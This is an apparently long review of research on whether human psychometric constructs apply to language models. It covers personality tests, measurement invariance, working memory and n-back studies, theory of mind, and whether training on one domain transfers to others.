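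*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of personality and attitudes to risk in 56 models. The measurement bias was largely similar across open models from one to 70 billion parameters. The paper nevertheless warns against concluding that models have no dispositions. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume the respondent has a body, so better tests might still reveal stable differences.

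Even without such biases, personality tests may have little to measure in models. *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn et al., 2026) argues that models' Big Five scores don't measure an equivalent of human personality. It found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and that four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

The paper also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that this training shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. That could explain the merging, because if training makes models describe themselves as more agreeable, conscientious, open and calm, and some models receive more of it than others, those four traits will rise and fall together across models.

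*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) looks for whatever structure the models' answers have, instead of testing for the human one. The main dimension it found was related to social desirability and to whether items describe an inner life. Such a dimension could distinguish models that readily claim feelings from those that deny having any. This difference may be real and stable without corresponding to any of the Big Five.

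Finding the expected number of factors isn't enough to establish even the weakest level of invariance. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave five models a questionnaire on how students learn, which in theory has five factors. The analysis suggested between four and seven, depending on the model. Claude's answers produced five factors, but three of the theoretical ones had merged into one. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker found that none of six models' answers reproduced the four scales of a humour questionnaire, whereas results from separate subsamples of people agreed closely with one another. That agreement makes it unlikely that the models failed because the questionnaire was unstable.

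Reliability can hide these differences, because it shows only that the items vary together. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development* (2026), people and model personas rated their own computer skills. Reliability was 0.97 for people and 0.94 for personas, but people chose the lowest rating for 21% of their answers and personas for 0.2%. About 14% of the people gave themselves the lowest rating on every item, and no persona did.

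### Why self-report doesn't settle the case for abilities

An answer on a personality questionnaire is a claim about how the test-taker behaves, and the researcher has no answer key to check it against. A model's answers can describe it as organised even if it doesn't work in an organised way. On an ability test, the answer is itself an example of the behaviour, so a model that correctly continues a new number series has done what the test is about, whatever process it used.

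Scoring for correctness also removes the bias that causes the most trouble in questionnaires, the tendency to agree with everything, because agreeing earns marks only when it is correct. A model that prefers option A on a four-option algebra test will get about a quarter of its guesses right if the correct answers are evenly distributed. This preference adds error to the model's score but doesn't make it look good at algebra.

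Models also differ far more clearly in ability than in self-described personality. Ilić and Gignac's highly reliable tests produced large, consistent differences between models for factor analysis. Only 3% of the variance in the Big Five scores lies between models, so correlations across models are based on very little variation.

None of this establishes invariance for abilities. Memorised answers raise the intercepts of particular items, and a shared answer format can inflate loadings. The chemistry results suggest that equal total scores can come from different strengths. The personality studies show that test results can have high reliability and plausible averages but the wrong structure, and this applies to ability tests too.

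A direct test would give the same newly written battery to several hundred people and to models from several dozen unrelated families. The battery would need items hard enough to distinguish among the strongest models. If the reasoning tests grouped together with the same loadings in both samples, and the memory tests did too, the correlation between reasoning and memory could be meaningfully compared across the samples.

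### How loadings can look similar by chance

Researchers often summarise the similarity of two sets of loadings with Tucker's φ:

φ = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ*aᵢ*² × Σ*bᵢ*²)

Here *aᵢ* is the loading of item *i* in people and *bᵢ* is its loading in models. A value of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional, and researchers commonly use 0.85 as a rule-of-thumb minimum for fair similarity.

Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in models. The order is reversed, so the test that depends most on the factor in people depends least on it in models. Yet φ is 1.64 / 1.74, or 0.94. The index measures loadings from zero rather than from their mean, so two sets of large positive loadings produce a high φ almost regardless of which test has which loading.

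Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found this problem in *Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer questionnaires as those people. For the questionnaire on work engagement, they shuffled the items many times and recalculated φ each time to see how large it would be by chance. For ten models, the real φ was no higher than chance could produce. Across all models, φ averaged 0.86, which passes the usual threshold, but it averaged 0.76 with shuffled items.

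The paper applies the same caution to the answers as a whole. On its overall measure of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that used no language model and was fitted to other respondents' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89. Without the statistical baseline, 0.81 might have looked like evidence that the model understood the respondents.

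The problem is likely to be worse for general ability, because when all the tests correlate positively (a positive manifold), they all load positively on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac's loadings on that factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Any two sets of loadings within that range have a φ of at least 0.92, even if the strongest tests in one set are the weakest in the other. A high φ between the human and model general factors would therefore add almost nothing to the finding of a positive manifold.

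Shuffling the loadings gives a lower benchmark for φ, and comparing two random halves of the human sample gives an upper one. A model result near the upper benchmark and well above the shuffled values would be good evidence of similar loadings. But if the loadings within each group are nearly equal, shuffling them will also give a φ close to 1, so φ can't distinguish a real match from a chance one.

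### When the method may be at fault

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges that models' answers to human questionnaires often lack the human structure, but cites cases in which other methods recovered much of it. Ye and colleagues inferred values from text that models wrote freely, and the results largely matched Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Lee and colleagues added detailed scenarios in which a model had to choose what to do. Agreeableness then had a strong negative relation to the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, as theory predicts.

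This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes from a failed questionnaire that models have no traits, because the questionnaire may be unsuited to measuring them. *Personality Without Persons* partly supports the objection, since the original human items did not represent the traits adequately for models but adapted items could.

But if researchers count every success as evidence for the construct and explain every failure as a fault in the method, no result could show that they are wrong. Recovering the human structure is also an easy test for systems trained on human text, as Hsu and colleagues showed with personas.

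Predicting behaviour is harder than recovering the human structure. Sühr and colleagues cite Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), who compared models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality with their performance on related tasks. The rank correlations did not support using the tests on models. A scenario method that recovered the human structure would have much stronger support if it also predicted what models did in new situations.

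Researchers can often check whether the method of giving an ability test affects the results by changing that method. Zeinfeld and colleagues gave the chatbots each exam as a PDF and asked only for a list of final answers. They could replace the diagrams with written descriptions for both students and chatbots, and let the chatbots work through each calculation separately. If the chatbots' disadvantage on the diagram items disappeared, the gap came from reading images. If it remained, the chatbots would be worse than equally able students at the chemistry in those items.

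## Checking particular relations: working memory, fluid reasoning and theory of mind

Working memory and fluid reasoning are strongly correlated in people, so they make a good first test of whether a particular human relation carries over to language models. Researchers have given language models many working memory tests since 2023. Most of these studies measure how much a model can keep track of, or examine why it fails, and provide little evidence on whether models that keep track better also reason better.

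### The relation in people

In *Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence Are Strongly Related Constructs*, Kane, Hambrick and Conway (2005) re-analysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults. The median correlation between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence was 0.72, so the two are closely related but share only about half their variance.

The figure of 0.72 is a correlation between factors, so it leaves out measurement error and whatever is specific to each test. Individual tests correlate much less. If a memory test and a reasoning test each have a loading of 0.7 on their own factor, their expected correlation is 0.7 × 0.72 × 0.7, or about 0.35. A study that gives models one memory test and one set of matrix puzzles should compare its result with the human correlation between individual tests.

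Psychologists disagree about why working memory is limited. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2023) describes one prominent view, the executive attention hypothesis, which holds that people differ less in how much they can store than in how well they keep their attention on relevant information despite interference. Matrix puzzles make a similar demand, because the solver has to keep a possible rule in mind while checking it and drop it if it fails. Process overlap theory explains the correlation between working memory and reasoning in much the same way. If these accounts are right, there is little reason to expect a test that measures only a model's storage to correlate with its reasoning.

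### What could limit a model

A model doesn't need to store earlier items in the way a person does, because the text stays in its context and attention can access any part of it. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave six open models the digit span test, in which the test-taker repeats a list of digits. People manage about seven digits, but all six models were nearly perfect even with 50. When the models had to reverse the list, the smaller ones became less accurate after 15 to 20 digits, whereas people manage about five.

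The same models did badly on tests of control. In the flanker task, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, the models were right about 40 to 60% of the time, compared with 93 to 96% for people. In a card-sorting task, the models had to infer the sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changed. They scored 27 to 44%, compared with 70 to 80% for people, and became less accurate as the task went on.

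The models seem to have ample storage but weak control, the reverse of the human limitation. But some of the failures may have other causes. De Langis and colleagues note that the models might have had trouble finding the centre of a string of letters. They also didn't let the models reason in writing, to match the time pressure on people.

Interference from similar material is another candidate. Wang and Sun asked models to report the latest value of each category. Telling a model to forget the earlier values barely helped, although people benefit from such instructions. People's accuracy also tends to level off as outdated values accumulate, while the models' accuracy kept falling. Wang and Sun therefore propose resistance to interference as the closest thing a model has to working memory capacity.

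If there were one such capacity, it should affect different kinds of interference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the latest of a series of values, and scores on the two tasks did not correlate across models. Every model had more trouble with the latest value, whereas in people new information more often displaces the old. Larger models were better at recovering the first value but not the latest, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that size helps with the latest.

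A missing correlation is convincing only if both scores are reliable and vary enough between models. If this one is confirmed, "working memory" in models covers at least two abilities, and researchers would then have to say which one they expect to correlate with reasoning.

### The n-back studies

Much of the research on working memory in models uses the n-back task. The test-taker sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In 2-back, the third letter in R, K, R is a match. The test-taker must keep updating a short list of recent letters and remember their order.

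Researchers usually score the task with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true matches that the test-taker reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches wrongly reported as matches. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is about 2. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, however often the test-taker answers "match".

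Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three n-back levels. They had chosen a d′ of 1 as the mark of a model's capacity limit, and GPT-3.5's d′ fell to around that value at 3-back, where people's performance also drops markedly. They concluded that the model had a limit strikingly similar to the human one, and suggested that this might reflect a constraint in its architecture.

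That conclusion assumes the model was doing the intended task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the two letters they were comparing, which showed the earlier letter each model had used. Four weaker models named the correct earlier letter in only 9 to 15% of 2-back answers. The weakest almost always behaved as if the task were 1-back. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood the instructions, and a researcher would not treat their score as evidence of a memory limit.

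Stronger models, including GPT-3.5, started correctly and then drifted towards an easier task as their errors accumulated. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 93% in 3-back. After seeing worked examples of every level up to 10-back, it named the right letter 72% of the time in 10-back. These models had an advantage over people because naming the letters left a written record of earlier comparisons.

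Models' n-back performance can decline for reasons other than misunderstanding the task. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the correct answers to earlier letters, so errors could not accumulate, and a check found that models had drifted to another version of the task in only 14 of 90 cases. Median d′ still fell from 2.57 in 1-back to 0.91 in 4-back.

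Most errors involved lures, which are letters that match an item one place too near or too far back. In 2-back, the median model reported a match for 79% of these lures but 4% of other non-matching letters. People are also especially prone to this mistake.

A model could make such errors because its attention lands on the wrong letter, or because the identities of other recent letters affect its decision even when it finds the right one. Gong first examined true matches that the models missed. The parts of the attention system that mattered most for the task pointed away from the right letter on only 16% of these misses in 2-back, and on 7 to 8% in 3-back and 4-back.

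On false alarms to lures, attention usually favoured the lure, as expected if these parts search for the current letter wherever it last appeared. But in 2-back, a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could detect that the letter was in the wrong place on 95% of those trials, so the models made little use of this information in their decisions.

Gong then intervened in the models' calculations. Sharpening their attention raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Partly erasing the identities of the competing letters raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. The largest model's d′ in 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its unaided 2.42 in 2-back. This is good causal evidence for interference, at least in models of this size. Erasure isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know which letter to spare.

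The limit doesn't appear to be built into the transformer architecture, although the 2023 study had suggested it was. Gong trained small transformers on n-back alone, and suitable two-layer versions performed about equally well from 1-back to 6-back.

Several theories of human working memory also involve interference, so people and models may fail for partly similar reasons. But a shared mechanism doesn't show that the relation between working memory and reasoning carries over to models, since interference may affect every model equally.

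The n-back task cannot represent working memory by itself, even in people. Kane, Conway, Miura and Colflesh (2007) found in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task* that n-back scores correlated only weakly with scores on a standard test of working memory span. Each test predicted fluid reasoning independently of the other.

### Written reasoning as an external store

People taking a working memory test aren't allowed to take notes, but models often can, because any reasoning they write becomes part of their input. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects performance on simple scorekeeping problems. In one, Leo starts with 15 points, receives two from Carol, loses two and then loses three, and the model has to give his final score.

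On 60 such problems with three to seven updates, 18 models averaged 31.7% when they had to answer with only a number, and 88.0% when they had room to write and were told to work step by step. They got 84.9% of single-step problems right, so lack of arithmetic skill wasn't the main obstacle. With 100 updates, accuracy without written steps fell to about 1%.

Neither version gives a good estimate of a fixed capacity. With written steps, 12 of the 18 models solved all 60 problems, so the test could not distinguish between them. Without written steps, the score partly reflected whether a model kept to the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because all its answers hit the length limit. When Hou and colleagues kept the original instructions but allowed longer answers, the model solved all 60 problems.

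Memory tests taken without notes are hard to compare with reasoning tests, which usually let a model write at length. A model that loses track of four updates when it can't write them down may still solve a long problem by recording each result. Its memory score is then weak evidence of the resources it uses to reason. A fair test of the human relation would measure both abilities with written reasoning and again without it. If unaided memory limits a model's reasoning, the correlation should be stronger without written reasoning, provided that the scores aren't bunched near zero.

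Hou and colleagues checked the scorekeeping test against an outside measure, a public leaderboard for using software tools. The rank correlation was 0.45, but single-step arithmetic had a correlation of 0.72 with the same leaderboard. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.66 to 0.09, so arithmetic may not be the better predictor. Still, the result is not evidence that keeping track of updates predicts tool use beyond what simple arithmetic predicts. Tool use is also a different construct from fluid reasoning.

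### NeuroCognition: memory and reasoning in the same models

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 tests of both abilities. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts Raven's matrices for fluid reasoning, a search game for spatial working memory, and card sorting for cognitive flexibility. In the search game, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. The player loses points for reopening a box known to be empty or trying one that can no longer contain the token.

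A player therefore has to remember past moves, but the models didn't because each prompt listed them all. Haznitrama and colleagues think this removes the storage part of working memory but keeps the part that uses and updates information.

Eleven people also did the task, averaging 0.90 without the list and 0.98 with it. They attributed most of their errors to forgetting. Several models scored close to zero in the picture version despite having the list. These models often named boxes that didn't exist or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't parse, so part of the problem was reading the picture.

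The best model solved 49% of the picture matrices, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study. On puzzles made of letters and other characters, nine people averaged 43% in the multiple-choice version, and Grok 4 Fast scored 69%. Models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range. So the poor card-sorting results of 2025 were not typical of all models, although these newer models could also reason in writing.

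Haznitrama and colleagues found that the average of the three tests correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This supports a link with general capability, but a correlation between averages can't show which abilities go together. They also report a correlation of 0.87 between the picture matrices and ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, but for only six models. The correlation calculated from the published scores drops to about 0.65 without Gemini 3 Pro, which scored far above the rest on ARC-AGI-2.

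Those scores also allow a rough check of how memory relates to reasoning. In the table, the matrix column averages seven types of picture puzzle, and the first memory column averages the easy and hard versions of the game.

| Model | Picture matrices | Memory game, pictures | Memory game, hard text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49% | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
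| GLM 4.6V | 36% | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 21% | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| GLM 4.5V | 13% | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10% | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The matrix scores correlate about 0.36 with the picture version of the memory game and −0.14 with the hard text version. Even if the ten models were independent of one another, the 95% intervals would run from about −0.35 to 0.81 for the picture version and from −0.71 to 0.53 for the text version. Both intervals include zero and 0.35, the correlation one might expect between two single tests in people.

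Testing more models of the same kind would not fully solve the problem. The two versions of the memory game correlate at only about 0.57, so the format matters a good deal. Several matrix scores are close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. When people could see the list of past moves, they scored so close to the maximum that the game could hardly have correlated with their reasoning either. The adaptation removed the need to remember, which may be part of what produces the correlation in humans.

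### Assumed more than tested

Other research shows that memory load affects reasoning. *CogniLoad* (2025) gave 22 models logic puzzles that varied in length, difficulty and the share of irrelevant statements. Most models became less accurate as difficulty rose. At the highest difficulty, GPT-5 scored 82%, while the weakest models scored about 10 to 15%. Accuracy was usually lowest when 25 to 50% of the statements were relevant, and some models recovered when the relevant share was higher.

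These effects come from changing the task for a given model. They don't establish that models with better working memory reason better, because effects within one test-taker don't necessarily match differences between test-takers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing 14 open-weight models on CogniLoad and other reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K. But CogniLoad's puzzles require both memory and reasoning, so a correlation with another reasoning test could come from the reasoning alone.

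Researchers who apply the human relation to models are therefore mostly assuming that it holds. In 2023, Gong and colleagues cited it as a reason to think that n-back scores might indicate a model's intelligence. As evidence, they reported that GPT-4 did much better than the other models they tested, but any general difference in quality would also explain that result. Freiesleben is more careful and calls the transfer of human relations to models "a non-trivial assumption".

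A proper study would need at least three tests of each ability, to estimate factors rather than rely on single scores. It would also need to measure a comparison ability, such as vocabulary, to check that the relation isn't just due to model size.

The sample need not be very large. If the true correlation between the factors were 0.72, about 33 unrelated models would give a 95% interval from roughly 0.50 to 0.85, before allowing for error in estimating the factors. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish a strong relation from a weak one, though requiring the models to be unrelated makes the sample harder to assemble.

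### Theory of mind, where the human pattern is itself uneven

Research on theory of mind gives a less definite human pattern to compare language models with. Much of the evidence comes from false-belief tasks given to young children. A child might watch a character put away a toy, see someone else move it while the character is out, and then say where the character will look for it.

*Language and Theory of Mind* (Milligan, Astington and Dack, 2007) combined 104 studies of children under seven and found a correlation of 0.43 between language ability and false-belief understanding. *Relations Between False Belief Understanding and Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) combined 102 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between false-belief understanding and executive control. This fell to 0.22, only about 5% of the variance, after adjustment for age and verbal ability.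 Older children tend to do better on all these tests, much as larger models do, so the adjusted figure is the better guide to what to expect among models of similar size.

Scores on different theory of mind tests also correlate only weakly. In *Minimal Coherence Among Varied Theory of Mind Measures in Childhood and Adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave a varied set of these tests to preschoolers, older children and adults. At every age, performance on one test only weakly predicted performance on another.

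Weak correlations between theory-of-mind tests across models would therefore match the human pattern. Strong correlations would count as a failure to carry over, and differences in model size could easily produce them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found that larger models do better on a standard false-belief test, so other tests that improve with size should correlate with it to some extent, whether or not they involve other people's beliefs.

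Most comparisons of language models with people use average scores. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but poorly at recognising a faux pas. In the faux pas stories, someone says something hurtful without knowing it, such as insulting a friend's new curtains, and the test-taker has to say whether the speaker knew. This was the only test on which Llama 2 did better than people.

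Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4's low score and Llama 2's high score were both misleading. GPT-4 usually declined to commit itself because the story did not state what the speaker knew, but it did well when the researchers asked which answer was more likely. Llama 2 tended to say that the speaker did not know, even in stories that suggested otherwise, so its high score probably reflected a bias towards that answer. These models are now old, but the example still shows that a model can score low despite having an ability, or score high because of a bias.

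Low scores on a test are a separate finding from scores that lack the expected relations to other tests. Suppose caution lowers every model's score on the faux pas test by 20 points. The test's correlations with other tests don't change, and it may still rank models correctly. Now suppose some models favour "she didn't know" for reasons unrelated to understanding people. They score well on the standard stories, but those scores don't predict their performance on stories where the speaker did know, or on any other test of theory of mind. Only the second result is evidence that the test fails to measure the construct in models, and researchers need several tests and many models to detect it.

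## Training one ability and measuring the others

Correlations across models can't show whether one ability depends on another. A more direct test is to train a model on one skill and see whether its other skills change. Psychologists have run similar experiments on people, most often by training working memory and then testing fluid reasoning.

### Working-memory training in people

Because working memory and fluid reasoning correlate so strongly in people, many psychologists expected that training the first would improve the second. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies. Compared with control groups that did some other activity, the trained groups gained, in standard deviations:

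- about 0.8 on the trained tasks or very similar ones
- about 0.3 on other working memory tasks
- less than 0.1, on average, on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Control groups matter because people often do better the second time they take a test. In a randomised trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, one group trained working memory for six weeks, a second trained processing speed and a third did nothing. Several reasoning scores rose, but the rise did not differ significantly between the groups. Training reasoning more directly may not help either. In *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training*, some of the 97 older adults trained in logic and planning, and they improved only on the tasks they had practised.

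Reviewers disagree about how much the type of control group matters. According to *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects*, meta-analyses that separate active from passive controls typically find no transfer to distant abilities. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which the type of control made no difference, but also calls the evidence for distant transfer practically non-existent.

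Despite these results, working memory and reasoning could share a cause that ten hours of practice doesn't change. In the same way, people with long arms tend to have long legs because genes and nutrition affect both, but surgery to lengthen someone's legs wouldn't change their arms.

The results don't refute mutualism either. In the earlier simulation of 16 abilities that help each other grow, the abilities correlated at about 0.5, yet raising one ability raised each of the others by only a sixth as much. At that rate, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory would add 0.05 to reasoning. A trial would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and *Reliable gains?* found that studies in this field were often far too small to detect even larger ones.

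The results do count against a more direct dependence of reasoning on working memory. If the correlation of 0.72 arose entirely because working memory limits reasoning, and the gain of 0.3 was a real increase in working memory capacity, reasoning should have improved by about 0.2.

### The experiment for models

Researchers can copy a model exactly and train each copy differently, which nobody can do with a person. A good experiment has four steps:

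1. Test a base model on a battery that covers several abilities.
2. Train one copy on a single domain, such as mathematics.
3. Train a second copy on a different domain, with the same amount of training and the same answer format. This copy is the matched control.
4. Repeat the battery on both copies and compare their gains.

*GlyphBench* (2026) uses this kind of design to compare a model trained on games with models trained on mathematics and on code, testing them all on the same reasoning problems. A copy trained on another domain may not be enough as the only control. If training on either domain raises the same general ability, both copies will improve equally and the comparison won't show the gain. Comparing them with a third copy, trained only to give answers in the right format, would show it.

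| Explanation | What it predicts after training on one domain |
|---|---|
| Common cause | If training raises the cause, all scores rise roughly in proportion to their loadings, whichever domain the model trained on. Otherwise, only the trained domain improves |
| Mutualism | Other abilities rise less than the trained one. Which of them rise most depends on the trained domain, and some gains may need further training to appear |
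| Separate skills | Only the trained domain and close variants of it improve more than in the control. Other scores stay the same or fall |

A failure to transfer therefore fits both separate skills and a common cause that training didn't reach.

### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the problems itself, and training made it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that reached the right answer. The table gives percentage scores.

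| Benchmark | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (expert science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

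In the controlled experiment, reinforcement learning improved every score. Supervised fine-tuning improved mathematics, science and planning but made the other scores worse, which researchers call forgetting. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast in published models. On tasks that need little reasoning, every supervised model they list had got worse, while all but one of the reinforcement-trained models had improved. Those models also differ in their data and base models, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. But both copies of the model in that experiment were trained only on mathematics, so it can't show that the gains came from mathematics in particular.

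The size of the transfer is also doubtful. Huan and colleagues summarise it in an index:

transferability = 100 × average relative gain outside mathematics / average relative gain in mathematics

A relative gain is the rise in score divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the reinforcement-trained model's relative gains on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. The index, recalculated from the published scores, is about 84 with ACPBench and 15 without it.

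The low starting score on ACPBench was probably not due to a lack of planning ability. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same base model and nearly the same problems, but with their own test settings. The untrained model scored 54.3% on ACPBench instead of 10.7%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 66.1%, a gain of 12 points compared with the 55 points in the original experiment. Its science score rose from 42.4% to 47.3%, and its instruction-following score fell from 66.2% to 59.6%.

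Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already followed instructions. Its planning score fell from 69.3% to 65.0% and its science score from 38.1% to 35.9%. They conclude that transfer depends on the base model. This may be true, but Gemma is weak evidence for it. Its MATH500 score rose by only two points, so there was little improvement in mathematics to transfer.

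### When a change of format looks like a change of ability

If training changes how often the scoring program can parse a model's answers, the resulting rise or fall in scores will look like transfer or forgetting.

After supervised fine-tuning, both of Cheng and colleagues' models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, a test of telling facts from fabrications. A model that had lost this ability entirely would still guess some answers correctly. The zero scores suggest that the models answered in the wrong form or not at all, so they are poor evidence that the models forgot how to recognise false statements.

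The opposite error appears in Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Three tests with low starting scores contributed about eight of those ten points, and the other nine gained less than three points on average. One of the three was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, on which the score rose from 9.2%, roughly the level of guessing, to 45.7%. Training only on mathematics is unlikely to have taught the model that much law, history and biology.

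A very small amount of training can change how a model answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. The examples can't have taught correct reasoning, so the model probably learned what a long worked answer looks like.

One safeguard is to check transfer on a test where the model already answers in the right format before training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims. Its MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, where the base model had no trouble with the format, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 83% to 88%, and supervised training alone produced no gain. The smaller gain on GSM8K is better evidence of improved reasoning,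 though a starting score of 83% also left less room to improve.

### Matching the amount of training

The difference between the two training methods may be partly due to how much data each used. In Hou, Zhang and colleagues' first comparison, for each problem, reinforcement learning used eight attempts and supervised fine-tuning used one worked solution. When they gave both methods the same total number of attempts, about 138,000, supervised fine-tuning transferred as well as reinforcement learning did.

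The length of training on one ability can also change how well a model scores on others. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the weak transfer from supervised training after one pass through 20,480 mathematics examples, then continued for eight passes. Scores on several other tests dipped and later rose above their starting level, so a researcher who stopped during the dip would have reported forgetting. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the science score increased from 44.1% to 63.3% and the programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%.

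Ren and colleagues also tried to identify what had transferred. When they removed the long passages of thinking from the worked solutions, leaving the same problems with short explanations and answers, the science score reached only 48.3%. Training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the science score to 53.0% when the examples included the thinking, although the game contains no science.

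These comparisons suggest that much of the gain came from ways of working, such as checking a step and going back after a mistake. These are closer to the shared executive processes of process overlap theory than to mathematical knowledge. The gain may instead have come simply from learning to write more before answering. A control model trained to write equally long answers without checking them would help to separate these explanations.

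### Training on four domains in turn

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a matched design. They used the same reinforcement learning method to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one domain (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles), so each copy can serve as a control for the others. The table shows gains in percentage points.

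| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on mathematics improved mathematics by only 1.5 points more than training on logic did, so most of the gain from mathematics training was not specific to mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned a good deal of mathematics from its original training text, and that practice in any domain helped the model use it. Logic, however, improved by 77 points after training on logic and by 4 to 13 points after training on the other domains.

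A single common cause doesn't explain this pattern well. If science and puzzle training both worked by raising one general ability, the ratio between the gains in mathematics and logic should be about the same after either. It was 5.7 after science training and 1.4 after puzzle training. Skills shared by only some domains, or abilities that help each other unequally, would fit better, though the published table gives only one run per domain. Such uneven gains could also contribute to the weakening general factor that Krakauer reports, if developers increasingly train for different domains.

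The gains in the science column from training on mathematics and logic are not evidence of better scientific reasoning. The untrained model scored about 10% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The copies trained on mathematics and logic finished at 20% and 22%, still below guessing.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two domains in succession. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4% on science, compared with 38.3% after science training alone. A model trained in the opposite order scored 40.8%. Mathematics training can therefore appear to help or harm science performance depending on whether it comes before or after science training, and a single measure of transfer would not show this difference.

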